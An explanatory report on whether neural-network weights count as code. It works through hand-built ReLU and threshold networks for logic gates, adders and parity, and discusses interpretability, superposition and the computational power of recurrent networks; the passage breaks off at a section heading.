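# Can a neural network's weights be treated as code? Logic gates in multilayer perceptrons and what they mean for interpretation

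## What it would mean for weights to be code

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of a simple part called a unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products, adds another number called its bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. In a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), the units are arranged in layers, and each unit takes its inputs from the previous layer. The multipliers and biases together are the network's *weights*. For a given architecture, meaning the number of units and how they connect, the weights determine everything else about what the network computes.

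In most networks the weights come from training, an automatic procedure that adjusts them until the outputs fit a set of examples. The result is a table of numbers that people run but seldom read, with thousands of entries in a toy network and hundreds of billions in a large language model. A compiled computer program is also a table of numbers, yet people do write and read programs. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could write small working networks directly as numbers and could identify what some trained networks were for. The paper named this practice *weight-space programming*. Whether it makes weights a kind of code depends on what "code" is supposed to imply, and a very small network is enough to distinguish the possible meanings.

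### A network of nine numbers

Take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a middle or "hidden" layer of two units, and one output unit. The hidden units use the *ReLU* function, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Let the weights be these:

- h₁ = ReLU(1·x₁ − 1·x₂ + 0)
- h₂ = ReLU(0·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)
- y = 1·h₁ + 1·h₂ + 0

For the inputs 7 and 2, the first hidden unit gives 7 − 2 = 5, the second gives 2, and the output is 7. For 3 and 5, the first unit's sum is −2, which ReLU turns into 0, the second gives 5, and the output is 5. This calculation from input to output is a *forward pass*. The network returns the larger of two numbers if neither is negative. For −3 and −5 it returns 2, which is wrong if the network was meant to find the larger number.

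With more units, the same arithmetic can be written with matrices. A layer computes h = ReLU(Wx + b), where W holds the multipliers and b the biases. Without the ReLU, two consecutive layers would reduce to one matrix multiplication and one addition, so extra layers would not let the network compute anything new.

Other sets of nine numbers also compute this function. Multiplying the weights going into h₁ by 0.4 and the weight coming out of it by 2.5 leaves every output unchanged, because ReLU(0.4z) equals 0.4·ReLU(z). However, the new table looks less like a rule for finding the larger number.

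An older kind of unit, the *threshold unit*, outputs 1 if its weighted sum reaches a set value and 0 otherwise. *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, a chapter of Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, gives an example about deciding whether to attend a cheese festival. Good weather has weight 6, a willing companion 2 and nearby public transport 2. With the threshold at 5, only the weather matters. Lower the threshold to 3, and the unit also outputs 1 in bad weather if both other conditions hold. One changed number gives a different decision rule. (A bias is the same device with the sign reversed: subtracting 5 and comparing with 0 has the same effect as comparing with 5.)

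Threshold units suit *Boolean functions*, which take a string of 0s and 1s and return 0 or 1. Results about threshold units carry over easily to ReLU networks. If the weighted sum z is always a whole number, two ReLU units can replace one threshold unit, because ReLU(z − t + 1) − ReLU(z − t) is 1 when z reaches t and 0 otherwise.

### How training sets the weights

Suppose the weight on h₂ in the output sum had been 0.5 instead of 1. For the inputs 3 and 5 the network would return 2.5, but the right answer is 5. Training measures error with a single number, the loss, which is commonly half the squared error averaged over the examples. For this one example it is ½ × 2.5² = 3.125. Calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. For the faulty weight the slope is the error times the value the weight multiplies, (2.5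 − 5) × 5 = −12.5, so raising the weight lowers the loss. *Gradient descent* moves every weight a small step against its slope. With a step size of 0.01 the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.625, the output rises to 3.125 and the loss falls to about 1.76. Training repeats this over many examples, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes all the slopes together by working backwards from the output.

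On this example h₁ outputs 0, and the slopes for all the weights into and out of it are also 0. Only an input pair with x₁ larger than x₂ can change those weights. The result of training therefore depends on the training examples and the initial weights.

This method is hard to use with threshold units. A small change in a weight usually leaves the output exactly as it was, so the slope is zero and gives no direction. Occasionally the change flips the output from 0 to 1, and *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* points out that such a flip can change the behaviour of the rest of the network in ways that are hard to control. The textbook's solution is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), a smoothed step. ReLU also works, since its slope is 1 wherever its input is positive. The term "multilayer perceptron" dates from when a perceptron was a threshold unit, though most networks now called by that name contain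 none.

### Three claims, and learnability

Weights are *executable* by definition. *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* (Atkinson, 2024) observes that weights paired with an architecture fully specify a network's behaviour on all possible inputs. *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself* (Irie, Schlag and colleagues, 2022) states that the weight matrix of a network is its program. This is right in the sense that weights are executable, but that sense is weak, because weights drawn at random are executable too.

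A stronger claim is that someone can *write* weights to a specification. This first requires that some setting of the weights computes the desired function. *Expressivity* concerns which functions have such a setting. Given enough threshold units, a network can compute any Boolean function, because one unit can act as a NAND gate and any logic circuit can be built from NAND gates. But a proof that suitable weights exist may not be enough to write them in practice, because it may require an impractically large number of units or may not give the weights' values.

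Interpretation goes the other way, from weights to a description that is shorter than the weights and that a person can follow. The description has to be shorter because anyone can mechanically convert a network into a Python file of multiplications and additions, one line per unit, which would be perfectly faithful but wouldn't help a reader understand the network. "Return the larger of the two" is a helpful translation of the nine numbers above, but it holds only for inputs that are not negative, and whoever offers it has to discover and state that condition. *Mechanistic interpretability* is research that attempts such translations, explaining a network's behaviour by working out the computation its weights carry out. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes its aim as a complete specification of that computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode. Neel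 Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* compares the work to recovering source code from a compiled program.

*Learnability* is the separate question of which functions a training procedure finds with feasible data and computation. Training can find only functions that the architecture can express, and gradient descent can practically never reach some of these, even when they have a short hand-written solution. A function that is learned is not necessarily interpretable, since training regularly produces weights that work but that nobody can explain.

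### The compiled binary

Most of the case for treating learned weights as code rests on comparing them to a compiled program. A programmer writes source code with named variables and comments, and a compiler translates it into a binary, a string of machine instructions without the names and comments. Someone who has only the binary can still work out what the program does, but this process, called reverse engineering, is slow. Chris Olah sets out the parallel in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), roughly as follows.

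| Ordinary program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Compiled binary | Weights |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Contents of memory | Activations (the units' outputs on a given input) |
| Variable | A neuron, or a combination of neurons, that represents a feature |
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |

A *feature* is a property of the input that a network represents and computes with, such as the presence of a wheel in a photograph.

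Olah uses the comparison mainly to answer the argument that neural networks are too large to understand. The textbook's network for reading handwritten digits has 784 input pixels, 15 hidden units and 10 outputs. Even if every pixel were simply black or white, there would be about 10²³⁶ possible images, far too many for anyone to learn what the network does by trying them all. Programs can also have too many possible inputs to try, but programmers can read the code, which describes behaviour over a vast range of inputs without listing them. The digit network's 11,935 weights are also a finite description of its behaviour, if anyone can understand it. Olah grants that the largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters, but answers that operating systems are also very large and people often come to understand them. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*,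 he guesses that any interesting real network is harder to reverse engineer than the Linux kernel. He means this as some encouragement, since a very hard task may still be possible.

The comparison also shows why interpreting a weight requires knowing what the units it connects represent. A statement such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for, and the same is true of a weight between two hidden units. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) call the weights "compiled assembly instructions" and label the units using feature visualizations, which are computer-generated images that strongly excite a particular neuron. They used these images to label the inputs of a car-detecting neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1. With the inputs labelled, they could see that the neuron's weights favour windows in the upper part of its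 field of view and wheels in the lower part.

Andrej Karpathy used the same comparison for a different purpose in his essay *Software 2.0* (2017). He described a trained network's dataset and architecture as its source code, training as the compiler, and the finished network as the binary. Software 2.0 programmers would collect and correct examples. He dismissed writing the weights directly as "kind of hard (I tried)". Trencseni reports in *Karpathy: AI is changing Software Engineering* (2025) that Karpathy has since added a "Software 3.0", one step further from the weights, in which the source code is an English prompt to a language model.

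Karpathy and Olah both compare weights to a compiled binary, but they disagree about whether it has source code. In his talk, Olah says that a neural network never had anything like source code, because training turns the developers' objective directly into parameters. His view seems more accurate. A correct compiler preserves what the source means, but a dataset lists results without giving a procedure for reaching them. A million pairs of non-negative numbers, each labelled with the larger one, would perfectly fit both the nine-number network and a network that also handles negative numbers. A dataset is therefore more like a set of tests than a program, and anyone interpreting learned weights is looking for source code that may never have existed.

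### Objections

One objection is that weights are simply data. The program is the routine that multiplies matrices, and the weights are a file it loads. Researchers describe weights both ways. *Position: Weight Space Should Be a First-Class Generative AI Modality* (2026) argues for treating saved networks as a kind of data, alongside the other kinds that generative models produce. Li, Xu and colleagues, in *End-to-End Synthesis of Neural Programs in Weight Space* (2025), call weights a "program modality" and train one network to produce the weights of a second network that adds numbers modulo a prime the user chooses. In *Program-as-Weights* (2026), a neural compiler turns a description such as "classify if this is urgent" into a small neural binary, which a fixed interpreter network loads and runs.

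Whether a file counts as code depends on the range of behaviour it can select. The weights of a large enough MLP can select any Boolean function of its inputs, whereas a JPEG only determines which picture an image viewer shows. The objection that weights are merely data therefore fails for architectures with that sort of range, though it has some force for a single threshold unit. The usual reply to the objection, that a Python script is also data to the Python interpreter, is correct but insufficient, because the same reasoning would make a JPEG code.

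Weights have no names or comments, but binaries have no comments and usually no names either, and they are still code. Weights also have no explicit branches. *Software 2.0* counts this as an advantage, because every forward pass takes the same number of operations. Yet a network can still behave conditionally. In the small network, h₁ contributes only when x₁ exceeds x₂, as if controlled by an "if" statement; the network computes both arms every time and ReLU sets one to zero. Ignoring these hidden conditions leads to mistakes. Voss and colleagues sometimes multiply the matrices of neighbouring layers together, skipping the nonlinear step, to see how distant neurons affect each other. For neurons that detect boundaries between fine and coarse texture, this method shows almost no influence from certain earlier neurons, because those neurons excite the detector in some contexts and inhibit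 it in others, and the two effects cancel in the product. MLPs do lack loops, which makes them closer to circuits than to general programs. An MLP goes through its layers once, so a program that repeats a step until some condition holds has to be unrolled into a fixed number of layers.

A worse problem than the lack of names is that a neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In a binary, Olah notes, most bytes hold one thing each, partly because processors operate on bytes. ReLU acts on one neuron at a time, which often encourages features to line up with single neurons in a similar way, but often they do not. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network uses overlapping groups of neurons to hold more features than it has neurons. Even a correct list of features may then not make the weights legible. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*,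 a 2026 note on Anthropic's interpretability research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, examines a one-layer transformer (the architecture behind language models). When the researchers rewrote its weights as direct connections between interpretable parts, the strongest connection from the text fragment "IN" to a next fragment led to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection had any effect, it made the prediction worse. Binaries also contain useless instructions, but it would be odd for the most prominent instruction in a routine to be harmful. How a network lays out its features is partly a matter of choice, though. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), forced most of a model's weights to zero during training and found small circuits whose connections were straightforward to interpret.

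The oldest objection to treating weights as code is that nobody wrote them. The essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* traces this objection from Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's 1988 epilogue to their book *Perceptrons* to Eliezer Yudkowsky's phrase "giant inscrutable matrices", and replies that it confuses the claim that people cannot write weights with the claim that they cannot understand them. The reply is a good one, but the essay is wrong about small networks when it concedes that no one can write weights by hand and that nothing suggests anyone ever will. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, points to networks that people have written unaided. He compares a language model's edits to weights with edits to a compiled binary, which are impressive but a worse method than writing source code and compiling it. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space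 Programming*, also distinguishes the ability to write weights from the ability to understand them. When GPT-6 Astra wrote a network to play the game Breakout, it first devised a rule (work out where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and then compiled the rule into weights, which is no evidence that it understands weights produced by training.

The line between written and learned weights is also not always sharp. In *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write as Code*, Kim (2026) had a language model write a program that fills over 97 per cent of another model's stored bytes with tables of text statistics, while gradient descent trained the remaining 103 million parameters. The program set those tables without training, but their contents come from data and no one chose them individually.

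Part of this objection still holds. The nine-number network answers 2 for −3 and −5, which is a bug if a person wrote it to find the larger of any two numbers. But if training produced the network from non-negative examples, no author's intention can settle whether the answer is a bug, and the training objective never covered negative inputs.

### What the cases test

This report applies these claims to nine cases, beginning with a single neuron. The NAND gate and the circuits built from it test expressivity and show how large a network grows when someone writes it gate by gate. Parity, the question of whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, contrasts expressivity with learnability. Ten-digit addition allows a direct comparison of written and learned weights on one task. For modular addition, the weights come from training, and the test is whether anyone can turn them back into a formula.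 Packing many AND gates into few neurons shows how superposition complicates interpretation for a reader who expects one neuron per gate.

Implementing a hash function tests whether written weights can carry out a long and exact computation, because a hash function scrambles its input so much that an almost correct answer is worthless. The networks that language models wrote for games and for recognizing digits test whether weights can be written when the task is harder to specify. Digits are the hardest to specify, since people recognize them without being able to state the rule. Reading trained weights without running the network tests whether a network can be interpreted from its numbers alone. The last case is the most demanding check on an interpretation. Someone who claims to understand part of a large trained network uses the explanation to write new weights for that part, replaces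 the old ones with them, and measures whether the network still works.

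## A NAND gate from one neuron, and the circuits built from it

The idea that simple units wired together can carry out logic came before any practical way of training them. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts modelled a nerve cell as a device that either fires or stays silent at each time step. It fires if enough of its excitatory inputs fired a step earlier and none of its inhibitory inputs did. If firing stands for "true" and silence for "false", the wiring can implement AND, OR and NOT. They proved that every such net without loops corresponds to a logical formula, and that every formula of a certain kind has a corresponding net. The second proof also gives a "convenient and workable procedure for constructing nervous nets to order".

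McCulloch and Pitts's worked example is an illusion in which a cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while longer contact feels only cold. In their net, the "heat" cell fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. The "cold" cell fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. These are written weights, and anyone can debug them by reading. The last moment of a long contact also meets the condition for heat, so the net produces a flash of heat whenever the object leaves the skin, contrary to their specification.

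Their procedure covers only formulas that are false when every input is 0. That excludes NAND, which returns 1 when both inputs are 0. The bias of a modern unit removes this restriction because it acts like an extra input that is always on.

### The gate

NAND, short for "not and", returns 0 if both inputs are 1 and returns 1 otherwise. A single threshold unit with weights −1 and −1 and bias 1.5 computes NAND as step(1.5 − x₁ − x₂), where step(z) is 1 when z is at least 0 and 0 otherwise. The textbook chapter *Breaking Through* uses this form. A network with one hidden ReLU unit computes NAND as 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

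| x₁ | x₂ | 1.5 − x₁ − x₂ | Threshold unit's output | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | ReLU network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Copies of this gate can be combined to compute any Boolean function. Feeding the same bit into both inputs gives NOT, because NAND(a, a) is 0 when a is 1 and 1 when a is 0. Applying NOT to the output of a NAND gives AND, and applying it to each input gives OR, because the result is then 0 only if both original inputs are 0.

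With these three gates, any truth table can be turned into a circuit mechanically. Each row whose output is 1 gets an AND that outputs 1 only for that row, with a NOT on every input that is 0 there, and ORs then join all the ANDs. If no row has output 1, the circuit "a AND NOT a" works. The resulting formula is in *disjunctive normal form*, and a set of gates that can build every function is *functionally complete*. Henry Sheffer published a proof that a single connective is enough in 1913, thirty years before McCulloch and Pitts's paper.

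### XOR and a full adder

XOR, or "exclusive or", returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. No single threshold unit can compute it. Suppose one could, with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b. The output for (0, 0) must be 0, so b is negative. The outputs for (1, 0) and (0, 1) must be 1, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b are both at least 0. Adding these inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≥ 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≥ −b > 0. The unit would then output 1 for (1, 1), where XOR is 0.

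Four NAND gates do the job. Let m = NAND(a, b); then XOR(a, b) is NAND(NAND(a, m), NAND(b, m)). *Breaking Through* gives a smaller network with three threshold units, in which two hidden units compute OR and NAND and the output unit takes the AND of their results. With ReLU the hidden layer again needs only two units:

- h₁ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ + 0)
- h₂ = ReLU(1·x₁ + 1·x₂ − 1)
- y = 1·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 0

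The output is 0 if the inputs add up to 0, 1 if they add up to 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 if they add up to 2. This network has the same nine slots for numbers as the one that returned the larger of two inputs, and differs only in the numbers that fill them.

A *full adder* handles one column of binary addition. It takes two digits, a and b, and the carry c from the previous column, and returns a sum digit and a new carry. The sum digit is 1 if the three inputs total 1 or 3, and the new carry is 1 if they total 2 or 3. XOR(XOR(a, b), c) computes the sum digit and takes eight NANDs. Two of those eight compute NAND(a, b) and NAND(XOR(a, b), c), and a ninth NAND combines their outputs to give the new carry.

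Five threshold units can do this instead of nine, because a single unit can test whether at least a given number of its inputs are 1. Three hidden units have weights of 1 on every input and biases of −0.5, −1.5 and −2.5, so they output 1 when the total is at least 1, 2 and 3, respectively. One output unit copies the second hidden unit's output, which is the carry. The other computes the sum digit as the first hidden output minus the second plus the third. Writing a network gate by gate is easy to do and check, but it leaves most of a neuron's arithmetic unused.

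A row of full adders, each passing its carry to the next, can add longer numbers. In binary 11 + 01, the rightmost column totals 2, giving digit 0 and carry 1. With that carry, the second column also totals 2 and again gives digit 0 and carry 1, so the result is 100, or 3 + 1 = 4. Thirty-two full adders, or 288 NAND gates, can add any two 32-bit numbers.

### Errors that grow, and a clamp

ReLU gates are always correct when every value is exactly 0 or 1. Values in real networks are often only close to 0 or 1, either because the inputs are measurements or because training left the weights slightly off. For example, one ReLU unit computes AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). If both inputs should be 1 but are 0.9, the output is 0.8. Computing the AND of sixteen such inputs takes a tree of these gates with four layers, whose outputs are 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The error doubles at each layer until the output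 reaches 0, when it should be 1.

Threshold units do not have this problem. The NAND unit above outputs exactly 0 or 1 as long as the errors in its two inputs add up to less than 0.5, so each layer begins afresh. ReLU networks can get the same protection from a *clamp* made of two units:

clamp(a) = ReLU(2a − 0.5) − ReLU(2a − 1.5)

Any value up to 0.25 becomes 0, and any value from 0.75 upwards becomes 1. For 0.9, the two terms are 1.3 and 0.3, so their difference is 1. The post *rotations in superposition*, on the forum LessWrong, describes hand-coded networks that use this clamp to carry a yes-or-no signal through several layers. The post prints the two terms in the opposite order, which would turn a 1 into −1. According to the post, a small error would double at every layer if a single ReLU(2a − 1) replaced the clamp.

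A single layer can both compute and clamp. The network 1 − ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.5) + ReLU(2x₁ + 2x₂ − 3.5) is a NAND gate with two hidden units instead of one, and its output is exact if each input is within 0.125 of its proper value. Reliability therefore requires roughly twice as many units. When many gates share few neurons, they interfere with each other, so a deep network needs some form of error correction. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) inserts a correcting layer between consecutive computing layers, because errors could otherwise grow exponentially with depth.

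A clamp makes a large error worse, since it turns a 1 that has decayed to 0.2 into an exact 0, and later gates cannot detect the error. Larger noise requires redundancy. *Fault-Tolerant Neural Networks from Biological Error Correction Codes* (2022) stores each bit in a code spread over several neurons, and decodes and re-encodes it at each gate. The paper demonstrates the method on a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers with six AND gates and two XOR gates.

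### How large the circuits get

The rule that turns a truth table into a circuit also turns it into a network with one hidden layer. For the row 101 of a three-input table, the unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) outputs 1 on that row and 0 on the other seven. Adding up one such unit for each row with output 1 reproduces the table. But a function of n bits has 2ⁿ rows, so the method can need up to 2ⁿ hidden units. (Listing the 0 rows and negating the result, when there are fewer of them, at best halves that.) A table for the sum of two 32-bit numbers has 64 input bits and therefore about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows, whereas the chain of full adders adds the same numbers with 288 gates.

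Addition has a small circuit because it has structure to exploit, but most functions have no such structure and need very large circuits. Claude Shannon showed this in 1949, for circuits made of switches, by counting. Each of the 2ⁿ rows of a truth table can hold a 0 or a 1, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different functions of n bits. In a circuit with s NAND gates, each gate takes its two inputs from the n input bits and the other gates. That allows at most (n + s)² choices per gate, and so at most (n + s)²ˢ circuits. If s is 2ⁿ/(4n), then n + s is less than 2ⁿ, and the number of circuits is at most 2 to the power ½ · 2ⁿ, the square root of the number of functions. With ten inputs there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions, and circuits of up to 25 gates can compute at most 2⁵¹² of them, a negligible fraction. With a hundred inputs, nearly every function needs more than 10²⁷ gates.

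This limit applies to networks even though a neuron can do more than a NAND gate, and it applies to any other kind of code for the same reason. A weights file of B bits can take only 2ᴮ values, so for a given architecture it can select at most 2ᴮ functions. Covering even half of the functions of n bits takes a file about as long as the truth table. For 40 inputs, that is about 34 billion 32-bit weights. The textbook's digit-reading network has 11,935 weights stored in 32 bits each, so its weights can select at most 2 to the power 381,920 functions, while there are 2 to the power 2⁷⁸⁴ yes-or-no questions about black-and-white images of 784 pixels. A large enough MLP can compute any Boolean function, but for nearly all functions it would be too large for anyone to store.

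Shannon's argument does not identify any particular hard function or show how hard the functions people care about are. Many of those, like addition, need only small circuits. The size can also depend heavily on the form of the network. Parity on many bits, for instance, takes a very long list of rows but only a short chain of XORs.

The same caution applies to the best-known universality result, the *universal approximation theorem*, proved in 1989. It shows that a network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired, given enough hidden units. *Breaking Through* points out that the number of units may be astronomically large and that the theorem provides no way of finding the weights.

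Finely tuned real-valued weights are often unnecessary for computing Boolean functions. Maass proved in 1997 that, for Boolean inputs and outputs, threshold networks whose weights are all −1, 0 or 1 can simulate a broad class of fixed-depth networks with real-valued weights, though the simulating networks are somewhat larger and deeper.

### Adding memory

An MLP forgets each input as soon as it has produced an output. Memory requires a loop. A single threshold unit that receives its own previous output can store one bit:

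new m = step(m + set − 2·reset − 0.5)

Setting m makes it 1, resetting makes it 0, and if both control inputs are 0, m keeps its value. McCulloch and Pitts already described nets with "circles", in which activity could reverberate indefinitely, and found them much harder to analyse than nets without circles.

A network with loops is called *recurrent*. With k threshold units it has at most 2ᵏ states, so it is a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed amount of memory. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) recounts that Stephen Kleene and Marvin Minsky proved such networks equivalent in power to finite automata. A finite automaton cannot check whether parentheses match when they may be nested to any depth, because it runs out of states for counting them. A *Turing machine* can, because it follows a finite table of rules to read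 and write symbols on a tape that never runs out. It is the standard definition of what any program can compute.

McCulloch and Pitts remarked that a net supplied with an external tape has the power of a Turing machine. Siegelmann and Sontag (1995), in *On the computational power of neural nets*, proved that the tape is unnecessary. For every function a Turing machine can compute, some finite recurrent network with rational weights computes it too. The units use the function σ(z) = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1), which leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, sets lower values to 0 and sets higher values to 1. One fixed network of 886 units can run any program given to it as input.

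The proof works by storing an entire tape in the digits of two numbers. A tape is equivalent to two stacks, one for the symbols on each side of the reading head, where a stack is a pile that allows access only to its top symbol. Siegelmann and Sontag's 1992 conference version, which needed 1,058 units, explains the encoding. Write each stack as a fraction in base 4, with the digit 1 standing for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. If q is the stored number, then:

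- pushing symbol s replaces q with q/4 + (2s + 1)/4;
- reading the top gives σ(4q − 2);
- popping the top symbol s replaces q with 4q − 2s − 1.

An empty stack has q = 0. Pushing 1 gives 3/4, and pushing 0 on top of it gives 3/16 + 1/4 = 7/16. Reading the top gives σ(−1/4) = 0, the symbol just pushed, and popping restores 3/4. Leaving out the digits 0 and 2 keeps a gap between stacks with different top symbols, so a single unit can distinguish them. Ordinary binary has no such gap, because 0.0111… gets arbitrarily close to 0.1000 as more 1s are added.

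The theorem assumes unlimited precision and unlimited running time. A longer tape needs more digits, but real hardware stores a fixed number of them. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) makes this point and adds that gradient descent seems unlikely to find solutions that depend on such precision. The result does not hold without the two assumptions, because recurrent threshold networks with finite precision and a constant number of steps per input symbol recognize only the languages that finite automata can (*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, 2023).

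Siegelmann and Sontag also concluded that, because their networks can run any program, no general procedure can determine from the weights whether a given unit will ever output 0. The question is decidable for recurrent threshold networks and for any MLP with n Boolean inputs, though an exhaustive check may mean trying 2ⁿ cases. No general procedure can answer such questions for all ordinary programs either, but programmers can still read and understand particular ones.

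### Two libraries of written networks

*A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (Bates, 2026) describes a package that implements these constructions. It takes the rule table of a Turing machine and returns a working network, without training. One example is a machine with six states and five tape symbols that checks whether parentheses match. The package can compile it into a transformer that runs one step of the machine in each forward pass. The layer that looks up the next rule has 30 detector units, one for each pair of state and symbol, and each is a two-input AND. A chain of seven full adders updates the head's position. Attention, the transformer's mechanism for retrieving information from other positions, finds the symbol last written at that position. The arithmetic is exact because the values that matter are 0s and 1s, but the builder has to choose a maximum number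 of steps in advance, which is 100 in this example.

The package also implements Siegelmann and Sontag's recurrent network, which can run any program if it has unlimited precision. In the version closest to the original proof, the stacks are fractions in base 40, and every pop multiplies the rounding error by 40. Standard double-precision numbers have 53 binary digits, enough for nine reliable pops. Bates reports that this suffices for inputs of eight parentheses, but the network miscounts after about four matched pairs. A four-layer version in base 4 is more reliable because each pop multiplies the error by only 4.

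*threshold-computers*, a library on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, contains whole processors made from threshold units, with every weight −1, 0 or 1. The smallest has a single instruction and 194 gates. One of the largest has about 8.6 million parameters and runs programs produced by an ordinary C compiler. *threshold-computers* calls its machines Turing-complete, but they are so only in the loose sense that a laptop is, because each has at most 64 kilobytes of memory and is strictly a finite automaton. The tests cover all 65,536 pairs of operands for the smallest machine. For most of the 16- and 32-bit arithmetic, trying every input is infeasible, so the tests cover selected cases and confidence in the rest comes from how the circuits are put together.

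The weights in these files also have names. One entry is called "boolean.and.weight", and another is labeled as an OR gate inside the second half of the eighth full adder of an 8-bit adder. Trained weights are hard to read when they lack names and comments, but weights don't have to lack them.

### Different weights, same function

Different weights can compute the same function. The NAND unit uses a bias of 1.5, but any bias from 1 up to but not including 2 works. The rescaling shown for the first nine-number network works for any ReLU unit and any positive factor, if the bias is scaled with the incoming weights. Hidden units within a layer can also be reordered, as long as their connections move with them. A layer of H units has H! orderings, or about 1.3 trillion for the 15 hidden units of the digit network.

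These symmetries make it misleading to compare or combine networks number by number. For example, swapping the two hidden units in the ReLU network for XOR gives a copy that also computes XOR perfectly. But averaging the weights of the original and the copy turns both hidden units into ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5), each with an outgoing weight of −0.5. For inputs that add up to 0, 1 and 2, the averaged network returns 0, −0.5 and −1.5, which doesn't match any logic gate.

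Bates argues that the H! orderings place a fundamental limit on interpreting trained networks. This claim seems too strong. Reordering units is like reordering the functions in a source file, and a reader who has understood one ordering has understood them all. A program can remove most of the ambiguity by scaling every unit's incoming weights to a standard length and sorting the units by a fixed rule. Bates also mentions that training may entangle units, which is a more serious obstacle because sorting and scaling do not undo it.

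They also don't help when two networks compute the same answers by different methods. McCulloch and Pitts observed that indefinitely many nets with different wiring can realise any given formula, and concluded that inference from a net's behaviour to the net itself "is not unique". XOR is an example. The network above counts the 1s and subtracts 2 if there are two of them. Another network with the same nine slots computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), the distance between the inputs. The two agree on all four rows of the truth table, but no swapping or rescaling turns one into the other, because they differ on other inputs. For 0.5 and 0.5, the first returns 1 and the second returns 0.

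## Parity: easy to write, hard to learn

The *parity* of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise, so XOR is the parity of two bits. In a *sparse parity*, only k of the n bits matter, and a learner has to work out which ones from labelled examples. If the second, third and fifth bits of six matter, the string 110010 gets the label 0, because only two of its three 1s are in positions that matter. Flipping any one relevant bit flips the label, so someone who knows all but one of the relevant bits of a random string knows nothing about its label.

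### A zigzag made of n units

Parity depends only on s, the number of 1s. A network can therefore add up the bits and apply a zigzag function that is 0 at even numbers and 1 at odd ones. One hidden layer of n ReLU units is enough:

y = ReLU(s) − 2·ReLU(s − 1) + 2·ReLU(s − 2) − … ± 2·ReLU(s − n + 1)

The first unit produces a line with slope 1. Each later unit switches on at the next whole number and turns the slope from 1 to −1 or back again. With three bits the sum has three terms:

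| s | ReLU(s) | −2·ReLU(s − 1) | +2·ReLU(s − 2) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −4 | 2 | 1 |

With two bits, this is the XOR network from the previous section. For a sparse parity, the weights from the irrelevant bits are 0 and k hidden units are enough. The network for 50 bits has 2,601 weights, all given by the one-line formula. A network built row by row from the truth table would need about 560 trillion hidden units, one for each string with an odd number of 1s.

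### What Minsky and Papert proved

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied perceptrons, devices that apply a fixed set of yes-or-no tests to an input and output 1 if the weights of the passed tests add up to more than a threshold. If the tests can be anything, such a device can compute anything, so the book restricts them. The *order* of a perceptron is the largest number of input points any one test examines. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron for the parity of n points must have order n, which means that at least one test has to examine every point.

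To prove this, suppose each test depends on at most k bits. Each test is then a sum of products of at most k bits. Reordering the bits does not change their parity, so the vote still separates odd from even after we average it over all orderings. The averaged vote is a polynomial of degree at most k in s, the number of ones. It has to cross the threshold between s = 0 and s = 1, again between 1 and 2, and so on up to n, which makes n crossings. A polynomial of degree k can cross a level at most k times, so k must be at least n.

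Neural networks can compute parity, although people often remember this theorem as a proof that they cannot. The zigzag network computes it and is consistent with the theorem, because each of its hidden units takes input from every bit. The theorem is also about expressivity, not learning. In an undated comment posted online under his name, Minsky objected to the idea that backpropagation had refuted the book, since almost all of the book concerns whether suitable coefficients exist. He added that backpropagation is a form of hill climbing and can get stuck on local peaks.

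### Hardness in the worst case

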